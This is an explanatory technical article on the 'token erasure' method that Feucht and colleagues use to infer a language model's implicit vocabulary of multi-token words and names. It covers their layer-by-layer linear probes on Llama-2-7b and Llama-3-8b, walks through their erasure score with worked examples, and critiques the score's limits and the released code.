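# Reading out a language model's implicit vocabulary from its layer-by-layer token representations

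## What is an implicit vocabulary, and why would a model need one?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next piece is. It receives text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list that the developers draw up before training. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word or a name may take several, and the pieces often mean nothing by themselves. An implicit vocabulary is a second list that, on one hypothesis, a model acquires during training. It consists of the words, names and set phrases that the model handles as single units even though they are split into several tokens. No file in the model contains this list, so researchers have to infer it from the model's internal activity. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) made what they believe is the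 first attempt to read it out.

### Tokens

Many models get their token list from byte-pair encoding, a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, and counts again. If "t" and "h" are the most frequent pair, "th" joins the list, and a later round may merge "th" with "e". In the paper's version, no merge crosses a word boundary. The procedure stops after a preset number of merges, and the finished list holds the original characters plus one entry per merge. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while other words stay split into fragments that depend on the pair counts.

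Those fragments can be odd. Llama-2-7b, which Meta released in 2023, has a list of about 32,000 tokens. Its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits "northeastern" into `_n`, `ort`, `he` and `astern`, where the underscore stands for a preceding space, so neither "north" nor "east" is kept whole. "Hawaii" becomes `_Hawai` and `i`, but "hawaii" becomes `_ha`, `w`, `ai` and `i`, so changing one capital letter leaves only the last token the same. "Patrolling" becomes `pat` and `rolling`, two English words unrelated to patrols. A preceding space can also change how a word is split. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) give the example of "Harvard", which is one token after a space and otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard".

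Language models can still perform well when text is split into tokens in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on text split in ways its own tokenizer would never produce. Across 20 benchmarks, the model kept 93.4% of its normal performance when the splits were random and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this tolerance varies by language. A lookup table that matched only exact token sequences would hardly explain how models recover words from such splits, since most random splits of a word must be rare or absent in the training text.

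### Layers, hidden states and probes

Llama and most other current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. Llama-2-7b has 32. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers that it takes from a table of embeddings. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position, and the vector that a position holds after a given layer is its hidden state. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ stands for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the update is

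$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions, and $m$ is the output of the MLP, the feed-forward part, which transforms each position separately. In a left-to-right model such as Llama, attention at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token on its list.

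The equation contains only additions, so each layer adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream, instead of overwriting the vector. Information at a position therefore fades only if later layers add something that cancels or outweighs it.

People cannot tell what a hidden state contains by looking at it, and a linear probe is one way to test for a given property. A researcher collects hidden states from one layer, labels each with some property of the input, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. The classifier can only weight and add up the entries of the vector, so high accuracy on new text means that the property is easy to extract. Feucht and colleagues probed for the identity of a nearby token. One of their probes takes the hidden state at some position after layer 5 and predicts, from the whole token list, the token just before that position.

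### The hypothesis

A model could in principle work out the meaning of "the second house on the left" each time from the words and their order. But the tokens `pat` and `rolling` have only an arbitrary link to the meaning of "patrolling", so the model has to store that link. Feucht and colleagues therefore propose that models develop, during training, a mapping from groups of tokens to meaningful units. They call these units lexical items, a linguistics term for words, names or expressions that function as single units of meaning.

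Multi-token words, names and idioms can all count as lexical items, but the link between tokens and meaning is arbitrary for a different reason in each. In "northeastern", the cause is how the tokenizer splits the word. A reader can divide it into "north", "east" and an ending, and a different tokenizer might preserve those parts. A name such as "Neil Young" is arbitrary under any tokenizer, because neither "Neil" nor "Young" identifies a particular singer. An idiom such as "break a leg" has a literal meaning that follows from its words, but that meaning is wrong when somebody says it to an actor. A model that handles idioms needs a record of the whole phrase and a way to choose between that record and the literal reading.

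Whether a sequence of tokens counts as an implicit vocabulary item is a matter of degree. On the project page for their paper, Feucht and colleagues describe such sequences as low in compositionality, and one of their examples, "Lake Louise", still gets part of its meaning from the word "Lake".

The argument from arbitrariness shows that a model must store something about these sequences, but not that it ever combines a sequence into a unit. A network could keep separate representations of "Neil" and "Young" in every layer, and later layers could use both to answer a question about the singer. Under the stronger implicit-vocabulary hypothesis, early layers combine the tokens into one representation, and later layers work from it. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), which argues for much the same idea under the name "inner lexicon", describes a soft lexicon rather than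 a table with one slot per word. In this lexicon, several vectors combine to form a word, and the same word may be stored in more than one layer.

### The neurons that suggested it

The idea came out of attempts to interpret single neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP computes on the way to its output, and it "fires" when that number is high. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with a modified MLP that made neurons easier to interpret, and looked at the passages on which individual neurons fired most strongly. Many neurons in early layers responded to the last token of a split word, such as one that fired on the "ing" of "Trend|ing". They called this de-tokenization. In late layers they found the reverse, such as a neuron that fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", the next piece of "stragglers". They described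 this picture as very preliminary, and later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

Gurnee and colleagues searched Pythia, a family of open research models, for neurons that respond to 21 compounds such as "social security" and "prime factors" but not to either word in other contexts. They found many that made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider body of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases; one responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Summing the activity of three neurons separated "social security" almost completely from every other token combination in their data. If the model has an entry for "social security", then, it is a pattern across several neurons, each of which is also part of many other entries, so examining neurons one by one would not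 produce a list of the vocabulary.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) extends the evidence for some early-layer process of this kind to twelve models from eight families, but only for words that are normally one token and that the experimenters split artificially. The study leaves open whether the process also occurs for words that the tokenizer itself splits, where an implicit vocabulary would matter most.

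### Why the last token

If a model does build one representation for a whole name, the natural place for it in a left-to-right model is the name's last token. In "Space Needle", the hidden state at "Space" depends only on "Space" and what came before. It cannot contain much about a tower in Seattle, because the next word might be "Jam" or "Station" instead. The end of "Needle" is the first position from which attention can draw on the entire name.

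Work on factual recall supports this. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a fact such as the location of the Space Needle becomes available in GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ran the model normally on a prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name. They then repeated the noisy run, each time restoring one hidden state to its value from the normal run. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at layer 15 for the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points.

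In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention from the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, to all but one token of the subject's name. In GPT-2, blocking the last token of the name typically lowered the probability of the answer by 50 to 100%. When they left the last token of the name unblocked, the model usually still made the same prediction.

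The same group measured how much information about the subject the hidden states contain. They translated each state into its 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many of these occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. At the last token of the name, the share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The share for the average of the name's token embeddings, before the first layer, was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. This is fairly direct support for the premise that the meaning of a name can't be assembled from its tokens alone. Most of the model's information about the sprinter Pietro Mennea is not in the embeddings of "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Some tokens carry hints, since the single most informative token of a name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. The translation into tokens is also only approximate, especially in early layers,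 although Geva and colleagues doubt that this alone explains such a clear rise.

The last-token rule has exceptions. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model may have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff", before it reaches "el" and "Tower". This depends on how common the name is and how much the context reveals. A left-to-right model also has no information about whether a token is the last one in a name. The hidden state at "York" in "New York Times" is the same as it would be if the sentence were about the city.

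Left-to-right reading may not be the whole reason either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the noise-and-restore experiment on models that fill in masked words and can attend to text on both sides. In such a model, the first token of a name can draw on the last, and vice versa. Yet the early peak again fell on the last token of the subject, though it was weaker and more diffuse than in comparable left-to-right models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with equal confidence. One of the two main models started from the weights of a left-to-right model and could have inherited the pattern, but the other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch.

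### What "treated as a unit" can mean

These recall experiments concern the subjects of factual statements, mostly names. Extending the idea to words and idioms requires defining what it means to treat a sequence as a unit, and researchers have used that phrase for different findings.

A word's individual tokens may become unreadable in later layers. For example, at `astern`, the last token of "northeastern", a probe might recover the preceding token, `he`, from an early hidden state but fail a few layers later. Feucht and colleagues call this loss of token information "erasure", and their method relies on it.

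The whole word may be decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from the hidden state at its last token. Kaplan and colleagues inserted such states into a fresh prompt asking Llama-2-7b to repeat a word. The model reproduced 77.4% of multi-token words from at least one layer. In a less demanding test, they checked only whether the hidden state reveals that a real word is present. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, then used a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Its accuracy reached 89% from the last token, but only 61% from the second-to-last token in words of three or more tokens.

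Or the model may use the whole, so that interfering with this one representation changes what the model then writes. The blocking experiments of Geva and colleagues are evidence of this kind.

None of these guarantees the others. A hidden state in Llama-2-7b has thousands of entries, enough to hold both a word and its tokens, so a word could be decodable while its parts stay readable. Token information could also fade for reasons unrelated to words, for instance because later layers fill the vector with information for predicting the next token. Decoding a word doesn't show that the model uses it, since a vector can contain information that no later layer uses. Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing offers limited insight into causation. The model may also use words that Kaplan and colleagues never recovered, since their procedure may have missed them or the model may spread them over several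 positions.

Feucht and colleagues treat the loss of token information as a sign that the model has combined the tokens into a unit it uses. This is an inference, and they acknowledge that there is no authoritative list of a model's real units to check it against.

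## What do probes recover about nearby tokens at each layer?

In "Star Wars", the hidden state at `Wars` is the first that can represent the whole title. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to test whether that state also contains the token `Star`. They found that at the last token of a name or a split word, both the preceding tokens and the last token itself become harder to recover around layer 10 of 32. On their project page, they write that this was the opposite of what they expected.

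### How the probes work

Each probe has a layer $\ell$ and an offset $i$. The probe $p_i^{(\ell)}$ takes the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ at position $t$ and predicts the token at position $t+i$.

In the sentence "He left Calgary again", Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into `_Cal`, `g` and `ary`. From the hidden state at `ary`, the probes for offsets 0, −1 and −2 should return `ary`, `g` and `_Cal`, respectively. Offset −3 falls outside the name, on `_left`. Offset +1 falls on `_again`, which the model has not yet received, so this probe measures how well the hidden state predicts the next token.

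The probe itself is a single matrix:

$$p_i^{(\ell)}\big(h_t^{(\ell)}\big) = W_i^{(\ell)}\, h_t^{(\ell)}$$

Each probe produces one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Hidden states in both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b have 4,096 entries. Llama-2-7b has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each of its probes has about 131 million weights. Llama-3-8b has 128,256 tokens, so each of its probes has about 525 million. Both models were tested because their vocabularies differ in size.

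Feucht and colleagues trained probes on the token embeddings, each of the 32 layers, and the final output just before the model converts it into next-token probabilities. At each of these 34 depths, they trained a separate probe for each offset from −3 to +1, for a total of 170 probes per model. They number the layers from 0, so their layer 9 is the tenth.

Each layer has its own probe, so a drop in accuracy between two layers can't come from applying a probe to vectors from a layer it wasn't trained on. But each probe uses the same weights at every position in a text. For example, the probe for layer 9 and offset −1 applies the same weights at the end of "Calgary" as at an ordinary "the".

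High accuracy needs careful interpretation because a probe can learn which tokens often occur together. Before the first layer, the vector at "York" is the same whatever comes before it, but a probe can still often predict the preceding token because "New" is a good guess. The vector can contain information about its actual neighbour only after attention has moved information between positions.

### Training

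Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of English text and code, while keeping the language model fixed. They trained each probe for 16 passes over the sample with AdamW, a standard optimisation algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 4. They chose these settings by trying random combinations and comparing accuracy on a separate Pile sample of 279,000 tokens. One probe took six to eight hours to train on an RTX A6000 graphics card, so all 170 for one model would take over 1,000 hours.

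The code released by Feucht (2024) trains the probes to minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a probe assigns to the correct token. It cuts documents to 512 tokens and measures batch size in documents, not tokens. By default, the script updates a probe's weights once every 30 batches. If the published probes used that default, and the training file holds the 1,000 documents its name indicates, each probe received only 128 updates. The script's other defaults, 8 passes and one document per batch, differ from the values in the paper, so anyone replicating the work would have to set those by hand.

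### Names that the model knows

The first test used CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts that Meng and colleagues built to study factual recall. A typical statement is "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". Feucht and colleagues kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. They then compared probe accuracy at the last token of each subject with accuracy at every other token in the dataset. Accuracy is the share of positions where the probe's highest-scoring token is correct.

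Probe accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a subject, but not at other tokens. This erasure effect appeared in both models. The paper plots accuracy by layer but does not state the size of the fall in the text.

On ordinary text (273,000 unseen Pile tokens), Llama-2-7b's probes for current and previous tokens also became less accurate with depth, while its next-token probes became more accurate. Feucht and colleagues describe this decline as smooth and gradual. Some loss of token information is therefore normal in this model, but the loss is earlier and steeper at the last tokens of split words. The Pile curve averages over all tokens, including these last tokens, so the decline at other tokens alone may be even slower.

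Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may overwrite `Star` and `Wars` as it builds a representation of the film. On the project page, they add that the fall happens at roughly the stage where Geva and colleagues found information about a subject building up at its last token. The match is loose because Geva and colleagues studied different models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, and two changes at a similar depth can have different causes.

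It is not entirely clear which prompts the published curves cover. Feucht and colleagues also added prompts that pair albums, films and series with their creators, which raised the number of correct answers to 12,135 for Llama-2-7b and 13,995 for Llama-3-8b. The captions give the smaller counts from before this addition, but in their code repository they write that they used the expanded file for all CounterFact tests. Separately, their test script filters for correct answers only if the file has a certain name, and that name contains a typo, so a rerun would include subjects that the model may not know.

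### Words and names in running text

CounterFact prompts are short and follow templates, so their format could have caused the effect. Feucht and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 500 Wikipedia articles (about 256,000 tokens). They split the articles into words at spaces and looked at the last token of every word that took two or more tokens. They also used spaCy, a language-processing library, to find named entities such as people, places and organisations. They left out dates, amounts and other numerical entities because Llama-2-7b has a separate token for each digit and might process numbers differently.

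| Last tokens tested | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact subjects | 5,063 | 5,495 |
| Multi-token words in Wikipedia | 80,606 | 91,935 |
| Multi-token named entities in Wikipedia | 36,723 | 36,723 |

The same pattern appeared for words and entities in both models. The result for words matters most for the implicit-vocabulary hypothesis, because an effect that appeared only for CounterFact subjects might have come from recalling facts rather than handling split words. "Intermittent", an example on the project page, is neither a name nor the subject of a factual prompt.

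Llama-3-8b's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2-7b's, so it should split fewer words, yet its count of split words is higher. This may be because Feucht's script tokenizes each word without the space that precedes it in a sentence, which can change the split, as with "Harvard". The counts for named entities are identical even though the two tokenizers divide names differently, so one caption may repeat the other's number.

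The script also treats adjacent multi-token words as one word. It marks every token in a multi-token word and counts a token as "last" only if the next one is unmarked. In "melodic twists", which Llama-2-7b receives as `mel`, `od`, `ic`, `tw` and `ists`, only `ists` would count as last, and `ic` would join the comparison group. If the published curves rely on this marking, the error weakens the reported effect, because it puts some real last tokens in the group that is supposed to show no erasure.

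The CounterFact filter limits that test to names the model has learned. Feucht and colleagues leave open what happens with an invented but plausible town or a person who is not famous. The Wikipedia tests have no such filter, but they don't separate familiar names from obscure ones. If erasure comes from a stored entry for a name, it should be weaker or absent for names that were not in the model's training data.

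### Position and length

The implicit-vocabulary hypothesis also predicts which nearby tokens probes should recover less accurately at the last token of a name. The model should combine the name's tokens once it reaches the end, so accuracy should fall for tokens inside the name but not for those before it. Breaking the CounterFact results down by position and length partly tests this.

Feucht and colleagues compared first, middle and last subject tokens in Llama-2-7b. They removed some cases from the plot for first tokens because in 55% of the prompts the subject comes at the very beginning, right after the special marker that Llama places at the start of every text. Probes with offset −1 recover that marker at high rates, which would have raised the accuracy for first tokens.

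The paper reports the strongest drop at the last subject token, but it is inconsistent about whether earlier tokens show one too. In the plot's caption, the erasing effect is limited to last subject tokens, and another appendix relies on there being no significant drop at first and middle tokens. According to the text accompanying the plot, though, the drop "still exists" at those tokens and is only less drastic. A smaller drop at earlier tokens would also fit the hypothesis, since a model that recognises a name early could start combining its tokens before the last one.

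They compared the last tokens of one-, two- and three-token subjects. The two- and three-token subjects showed a pattern similar to the overall result. In single-token subjects, where the last token is also the first, the probes recovered the previous token at rates near 100% even without the start marker, which is higher than for tokens outside subjects.

This is the best evidence that the effect has something to do with combining tokens. A single-token name such as "Iran" refers to something and ends at its last token, just as a longer name does, but the model has nothing to combine, and the previous token belongs to the surrounding sentence. If reaching the end of a known name were enough to make the preceding token unreadable, single-token names should show the loss too. However, the near-perfect accuracy may be partly due to the templates. The words before a subject come from a limited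 set of phrasings, so a probe could predict many of them without much information from the hidden state.

These comparisons also shaped the erasure score, which rises with losses inside a candidate sequence and falls with losses outside it.

### Did the probes have too little training data?

Feucht and colleagues consider in detail the alternative explanation that the training sample contained too few tokens from names for the probes to learn to recognise them well. The fall in accuracy would then reflect the probes rather than the model.

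The sample was small for the task. Spread evenly, 428,000 tokens would provide about 13 training examples for each token in Llama-2-7b's vocabulary and about three for each in Llama-3-8b's. Some tokens are far more common than others in real text, so many must have had fewer examples or none. A probe has a separate row of weights for each token, and it cannot learn a useful row without examples of that token.

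Their first reply is that poor recognition of name tokens would significantly lower accuracy at first and middle tokens too, and they report no such drop. This reply relies on the stronger of the two accounts above. If there is a milder drop at those positions, the reply shows only that poor recognition of name tokens can't explain the whole effect. First tokens are also a weak test for the probes with negative offsets, because the token those probes must name lies outside the subject. Middle tokens are a better comparison, but two-token names have none.

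For their second reply, they counted how often each test sequence occurred in the probe training data. Subject and non-subject sequences occurred at similar rates, and the median count was zero for both. The effect remained after they removed the few non-subject sequences that were frequent in training. In Feucht's code, such a count records the token to be named together with the token at the current position and ignores anything in between, so "the big tower" and "the small tower" count as the same sequence at offset −2.

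At least half of the non-subject sequences never occurred in training, which rules out a simple form of the objection, that probes do well on ordinary text only because they have memorised common pairs. But name tokens could still be rarer individually even if the pair counts match, and this matters because a probe's weights for `g` improve with every example of `g`, whatever follows it. A median of zero also doesn't show how often the more frequent half of each group occurred.

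The shape of the curves is also evidence against the objection. The probes for every layer had the same training tokens, so a shortage of examples would by itself lower accuracy at all depths, but accuracy at last tokens starts out much higher and then falls. A shortage could still cause this pattern if it affected later layers more. This is possible because a token's vector stays close to its embedding at first and depends more on context later, so a later probe may need more examples to learn the same token. But this explanation would still have to account for why accuracy falls so much more at last tokens than at others.

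That explanation is harder to accept for multi-token words. By the paper's count, the last tokens of these words make up nearly a third of Llama-2-7b's tokens in the Wikipedia sample. If the Pile sample was similar, the probes trained on tens of thousands of such positions, so too little training on word endings in general can hardly explain their failure there. Last tokens may still store information about their neighbours in a different form, which a probe shared by all positions misses. The information would then be present but unreadable to these probes.

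Feucht and colleagues make both replies only for Llama-2-7b. The objection is stronger for Llama-3-8b, because its probes had to learn roughly four times as many tokens from the same documents.

### Evidence from other models

Feucht and colleagues presented the result in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They tested English text on two Llama models of similar size, both now more than two years old, and list the lack of larger or non-Llama models as a limitation. Feucht's training script has an option for Pythia-6.9b, but the paper reports no results for it. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication on another model, although the code and trained probes are public.

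Later work tends to cite the finding without retesting it. *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, for instance, cites it as complementary evidence, but its experiments on twelve models swap internal vectors between runs and do not test whether nearby tokens become unreadable.

In the closest parallel, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Wikipedia text to identify the current token. They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with and without instruction tuning, and two embedding models, which convert a text into a vector for search and comparison. The probes were highly accurate in the earliest layers. Accuracy fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the end.

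This result supports the finding that token identity becomes harder to read after the early layers, and extends it to newer models. It does not test the erasure effect, because Rizwan and colleagues did not probe for preceding tokens or separate the last tokens of words from the rest. Their probe accuracy also reaches its low point deeper in the network than the fall at around layer 10 in Llama-2-7b. The partial recovery suggests that a fall in accuracy does not prove the information has gone.

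Their probe has an advantage with rare tokens because it learns a single transformation of the hidden state and compares the result with the model's own token embeddings, instead of learning separate weights for each token. With hidden states of 4,096 entries, this takes about 17 million weights instead of 131 million, and examples of common tokens also help the probe recognise rare ones. Repeating the tests at last tokens with this kind of probe would address the training-data objection more directly than counting pairs.

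## How is a list of vocabulary items computed from the probes?

The accuracy curves average over thousands of positions, so they can't show whether Llama-2-7b treats "Calgary" as a unit in one particular sentence. Feucht and colleagues therefore designed an erasure score, $\psi$, for individual token sequences. The score is high when the tokens inside a sequence become harder to recover over the early layers while the tokens just before it do not. They used the score to cut documents into segments, then ranked the segments that occurred more than once by their average score to produce a list of candidate vocabulary items.

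### The fall in probability for one token

Accuracy is too coarse for a single position, because a probe's top guess there is simply right or wrong. The probability that the probe gives to the correct token can change by any amount. For a position $t$ and an offset $i$, the fall in that probability is

$$\delta(t,i) = P_{p_i^{(1)}}\big(t+i \mid h_t^{(1)}\big) - P_{p_i^{(L)}}\big(t+i \mid h_t^{(L)}\big)$$

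The first term is the probability that the layer-1 probe gives to the actual token at position $t+i$. The second is the probability that the probe for a later layer $L$ gives to the same token. Feucht and colleagues set $L$ to 9 for both models. They number layers from 0, so the score compares the second layer with the tenth.

Suppose that at `ary`, the last token of "Calgary", the layer-1 probe gives the preceding token `g` a probability of 0.9 and the layer-9 probe gives it 0.1, so the fall, $\delta$, is 0.8. If a token becomes easier to recover, $\delta$ is negative. The fall can't be larger than the probability at layer 1, so a token inside the sequence with a very low layer-1 probability can add almost nothing to the score, whatever its probability at layer 9.

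The paper doesn't explain why the comparison starts at layer 1. At an earlier starting point, a position would hold less information about preceding tokens that could later be lost, because that information reaches it only through attention.

### The erasure score

A sequence that runs from position $p$ to position $q$ contains $n = q-p+1$ tokens. Its score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \big[\, s(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + s(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2) \,\big]}{2n+1}$$

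The term $\delta(q,0)$ is the fall for the last token itself. The sum goes through every position in the sequence and adds or subtracts the falls for the tokens one and two places before it. The sign $s(t,i)$ depends on whether the token to be recovered lies inside the sequence:

$$s(t,i) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } t+i < p \\ +1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Feucht's code applies this rule. The formula contains $1+2n$ falls, one for the last token and two for each of the $n$ positions, so $\psi$ is an average of signed falls and lies between −1 and 1.

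Feucht and colleagues use the minus sign because, when they inspected individual documents, they saw that the probes' probabilities for tokens outside a presumed lexical item were "maintained across layers, or even promoted". A fall in an outside token's probability therefore suggests that the sequence has the wrong boundary.

In the example sentence "He left Calgary again", the tokens of the name are `_Cal`, `g` and `ary`. The falls in this table are invented to show the calculation.

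| Position | Token to recover | Fall (invented) | Counted for `_Cal g ary` | Counted for `g ary` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ary` | `ary` | 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| `ary` | `g` | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| `ary` | `_Cal` | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| `g` | `_Cal` | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| `g` | `_left` | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| `_Cal` | `_left` | 0.1 | −0.1 | not used |
| `_Cal` | `_He` | 0 | 0 | not used |
| Sum | | | 2.1 | 0.4 |
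| Divisor | | | 7 | 5 |
| $\psi$ | | | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The full name scores 0.30. The shorter sequence `g ary` scores only 0.08 because it excludes `_Cal`, whose two large falls now lower its score.

A word ending by itself scores even lower. For `ary` alone, the score is (0.6 − 0.8 − 0.5)/3, or about −0.23. The sample output in Feucht and colleagues' code repository also includes negative scores for word endings, such as −0.335 for `itions` (from "compositions") and −0.231 for `ations` (from "improvisations"). The project page gives a range of 0.0 to 1.0, but segments like these fall below it.

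The score rules out an extra word at the front less clearly. If `_left` joins the sequence, both falls for `_left` count as rewards instead of penalties, and the divisor grows from 7 to 9. Assuming the tokens before `_left` stay equally readable, the new score is 2.5/9, or 0.28. That is barely below the score for the name alone, and slightly different numbers would put "left Calgary" ahead.

The formula has no term for tokens that come after the sequence. When `ary` loses `_Cal`, this counts against `g ary`, which starts too late, but nothing that `ary` loses counts against `_Cal g`, which ends too early. `_Cal g` only misses the rewards from `ary`. That is enough of a disadvantage in this example, where `_Cal g` scores 0.06 if `g` becomes harder to recover from its own position by 0.1.

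Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for the token three places back but left them out of the score. So in a ten-token sequence, no term in the score measures whether the last position still contains information about the first seven tokens. A long sequence can score well because each position loses information about the two tokens before it, even if no single hidden state represents the whole phrase.

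### How much of the score can come from erasure?

Dividing by the number of terms is meant to make sequences of different lengths comparable, but it only partly succeeds because the mix of rewards and penalties changes with length.

A sequence of two or more tokens always has three penalty terms. Two come from the first token, whose neighbours one and two places back both lie outside, and one comes from the second token, whose neighbour two places back lies outside. The remaining $2n-2$ terms are rewards. Suppose that every token inside the sequence goes from perfectly readable to completely unreadable, while the outside tokens stay exactly as readable as before. The score is then

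$$\frac{2n-2}{2n+1}$$

which is 0.40 for two tokens, 0.57 for three and 0.67 for four. Erasure inside the sequence can't push the score any higher.

Nine of the ten highest-scoring entries for Llama-2-7b on the Pile are above this ceiling, and the exception is a line of 72 equals signs. For example, "Storm", which the published list gives as two tokens, has an average score of 0.716 over four occurrences. The score averages five terms, so the signed falls must add up to about 3.58. The two reward terms can contribute at most 2, so the three penalty terms must contribute at least 1.58. These are subtracted, so the outside tokens must have become easier to recover between layers 1 and 9, by an average of more than 0.5 each.

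This calculation uses the published formula and scores, and assumes that the formula produced those scores. The released code differs from the formula only near the start of a document, where a token one or two places back may not exist. Feucht's script then drops the missing terms from both the sum and the divisor. Directly after the marker that opens the document, this raises the maximum score for two tokens to 0.50, still well below the score for "storm".

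The token counts in the published lists are also unreliable. They appear to come from tokenizing each entry again on its own, with the start marker included. "The Park" has a count of three in the Llama-2-7b list, although `_the` and `_Park` should be one token each. If so, most entries are one token shorter than their count, which makes the ceiling lower and the excess larger. "Storm" would then be a single token, but the lists exclude single tokens, so the tokenizer must have split it differently in the documents, perhaps inside a longer word. Even if it was three or four tokens there, 0.716 would exceed the ceiling.

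Single tokens in the repository's sample output show the same thing without any averaging. A single token's score has one reward and two penalties, so the token's own loss can contribute at most 0.33. Yet `cuss` (from "percussive") scores 0.398, `fifth` scores 0.384 and the ordinary word `using` scores 0.357.

A high $\psi$ therefore reflects both the erasure of tokens inside the sequence and a gain in the readability of tokens before it. The gain may help locate where an item begins, but it is not erasure. A sequence with moderate erasure and a large gain in the readability of the tokens before it can outrank one whose own tokens have become completely unreadable.

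The score also rewards falls in accuracy at middle tokens as much as falls at the last token, although the evidence for them is weaker. The clearest falls occurred at the last tokens of names, and the paper is inconsistent about whether middle tokens show any. If only the last token lost information, just three terms could add to the score of a sequence of three or more tokens, and the maximum score would be $3/(2n+1)$. That is 0.43 for three tokens and 0.33 for four, so longer words would score lower even if the model combined their tokens perfectly.

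### Cutting a document into segments

The next stage uses the score to rank every possible sequence in a document, from single tokens up to the full text. It goes down the list from the highest score and accepts each sequence as a segment if it doesn't overlap one already accepted. Single tokens fill any remaining gaps, so the segments cover the whole document.

By default, the released script reads only the first 256 tokens of each document, which gives 32,896 candidate sequences. The script omits a loop in the published pseudocode that would score the same sequences many times.

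The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available option at each step and never revises an earlier choice. If a sequence with a score of 0.50 overlaps two neighbours that score 0.45 each, the procedure keeps that sequence and rejects both neighbours. Segments also can't be nested, so at any one place in a text the procedure can accept "New York Times" or "New York" but not both, even if the model has an entry for each.

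Feucht and colleagues illustrate the result with a Wikipedia sentence about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits 15 of the sentence's words into multiple tokens. The procedure recovered five of them exactly: "dramatic" (0.582), "twists" (0.555), "stride" (0.315), "melodic" (0.234) and "silences" (0.203). It recovered two more with neighbouring text attached, as "Monk'" and "flat ninths,". The other eight, including "compositions", "dissonances" and "hesitations", remained split.

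"Dramatic" got the highest score in the sentence, while "chromatic" was one of the words whose tokens weren't joined. Both words have two tokens and end in `atic`, so the result doesn't depend on the ending alone. One sentence isn't enough to tell whether the difference comes from the first token, the surrounding text or the way the model handles the two words.

A single token can block a longer sequence that contains it, as happened with "percussive". Its middle token, `cuss`, had the fourth-highest score in the sentence, and none of the three higher-scoring segments overlapped the word, so "percussive" as a whole must have scored lower than `cuss`. Once the procedure had accepted `cuss`, it could no longer accept the full word. In "fifths", the procedure likewise accepted `fifth` first, leaving "s," as a separate segment.

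The algorithm sets no minimum score for a segment. In the Monk sentence, "together," became a segment with a score of 0.028, and ", and fast whole" with 0.016. On their project page, Feucht and colleagues colour only multi-token segments that score above 0.10.

### From segments to a ranked list

To build a vocabulary for a model, Feucht and colleagues segmented 500 documents and kept every multi-token segment that occurred more than once. They ranked these segments by average score. They did this for both models with two sets of documents, one from Wikipedia and one from the Pile.

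A sequence's published average score covers only the places where the procedure accepted it as a segment. If a name appears 20 times and becomes a segment in 10 of them, the other 10 don't lower its average. The average therefore doesn't show how consistently the model treats the sequence as a unit.

Most of the averages are based on very few occurrences. Of the 50 top entries for Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia, 38 occurred only twice as segments. The most frequent of the 50 was "North Dakota", with ten occurrences and an average of 0.601.

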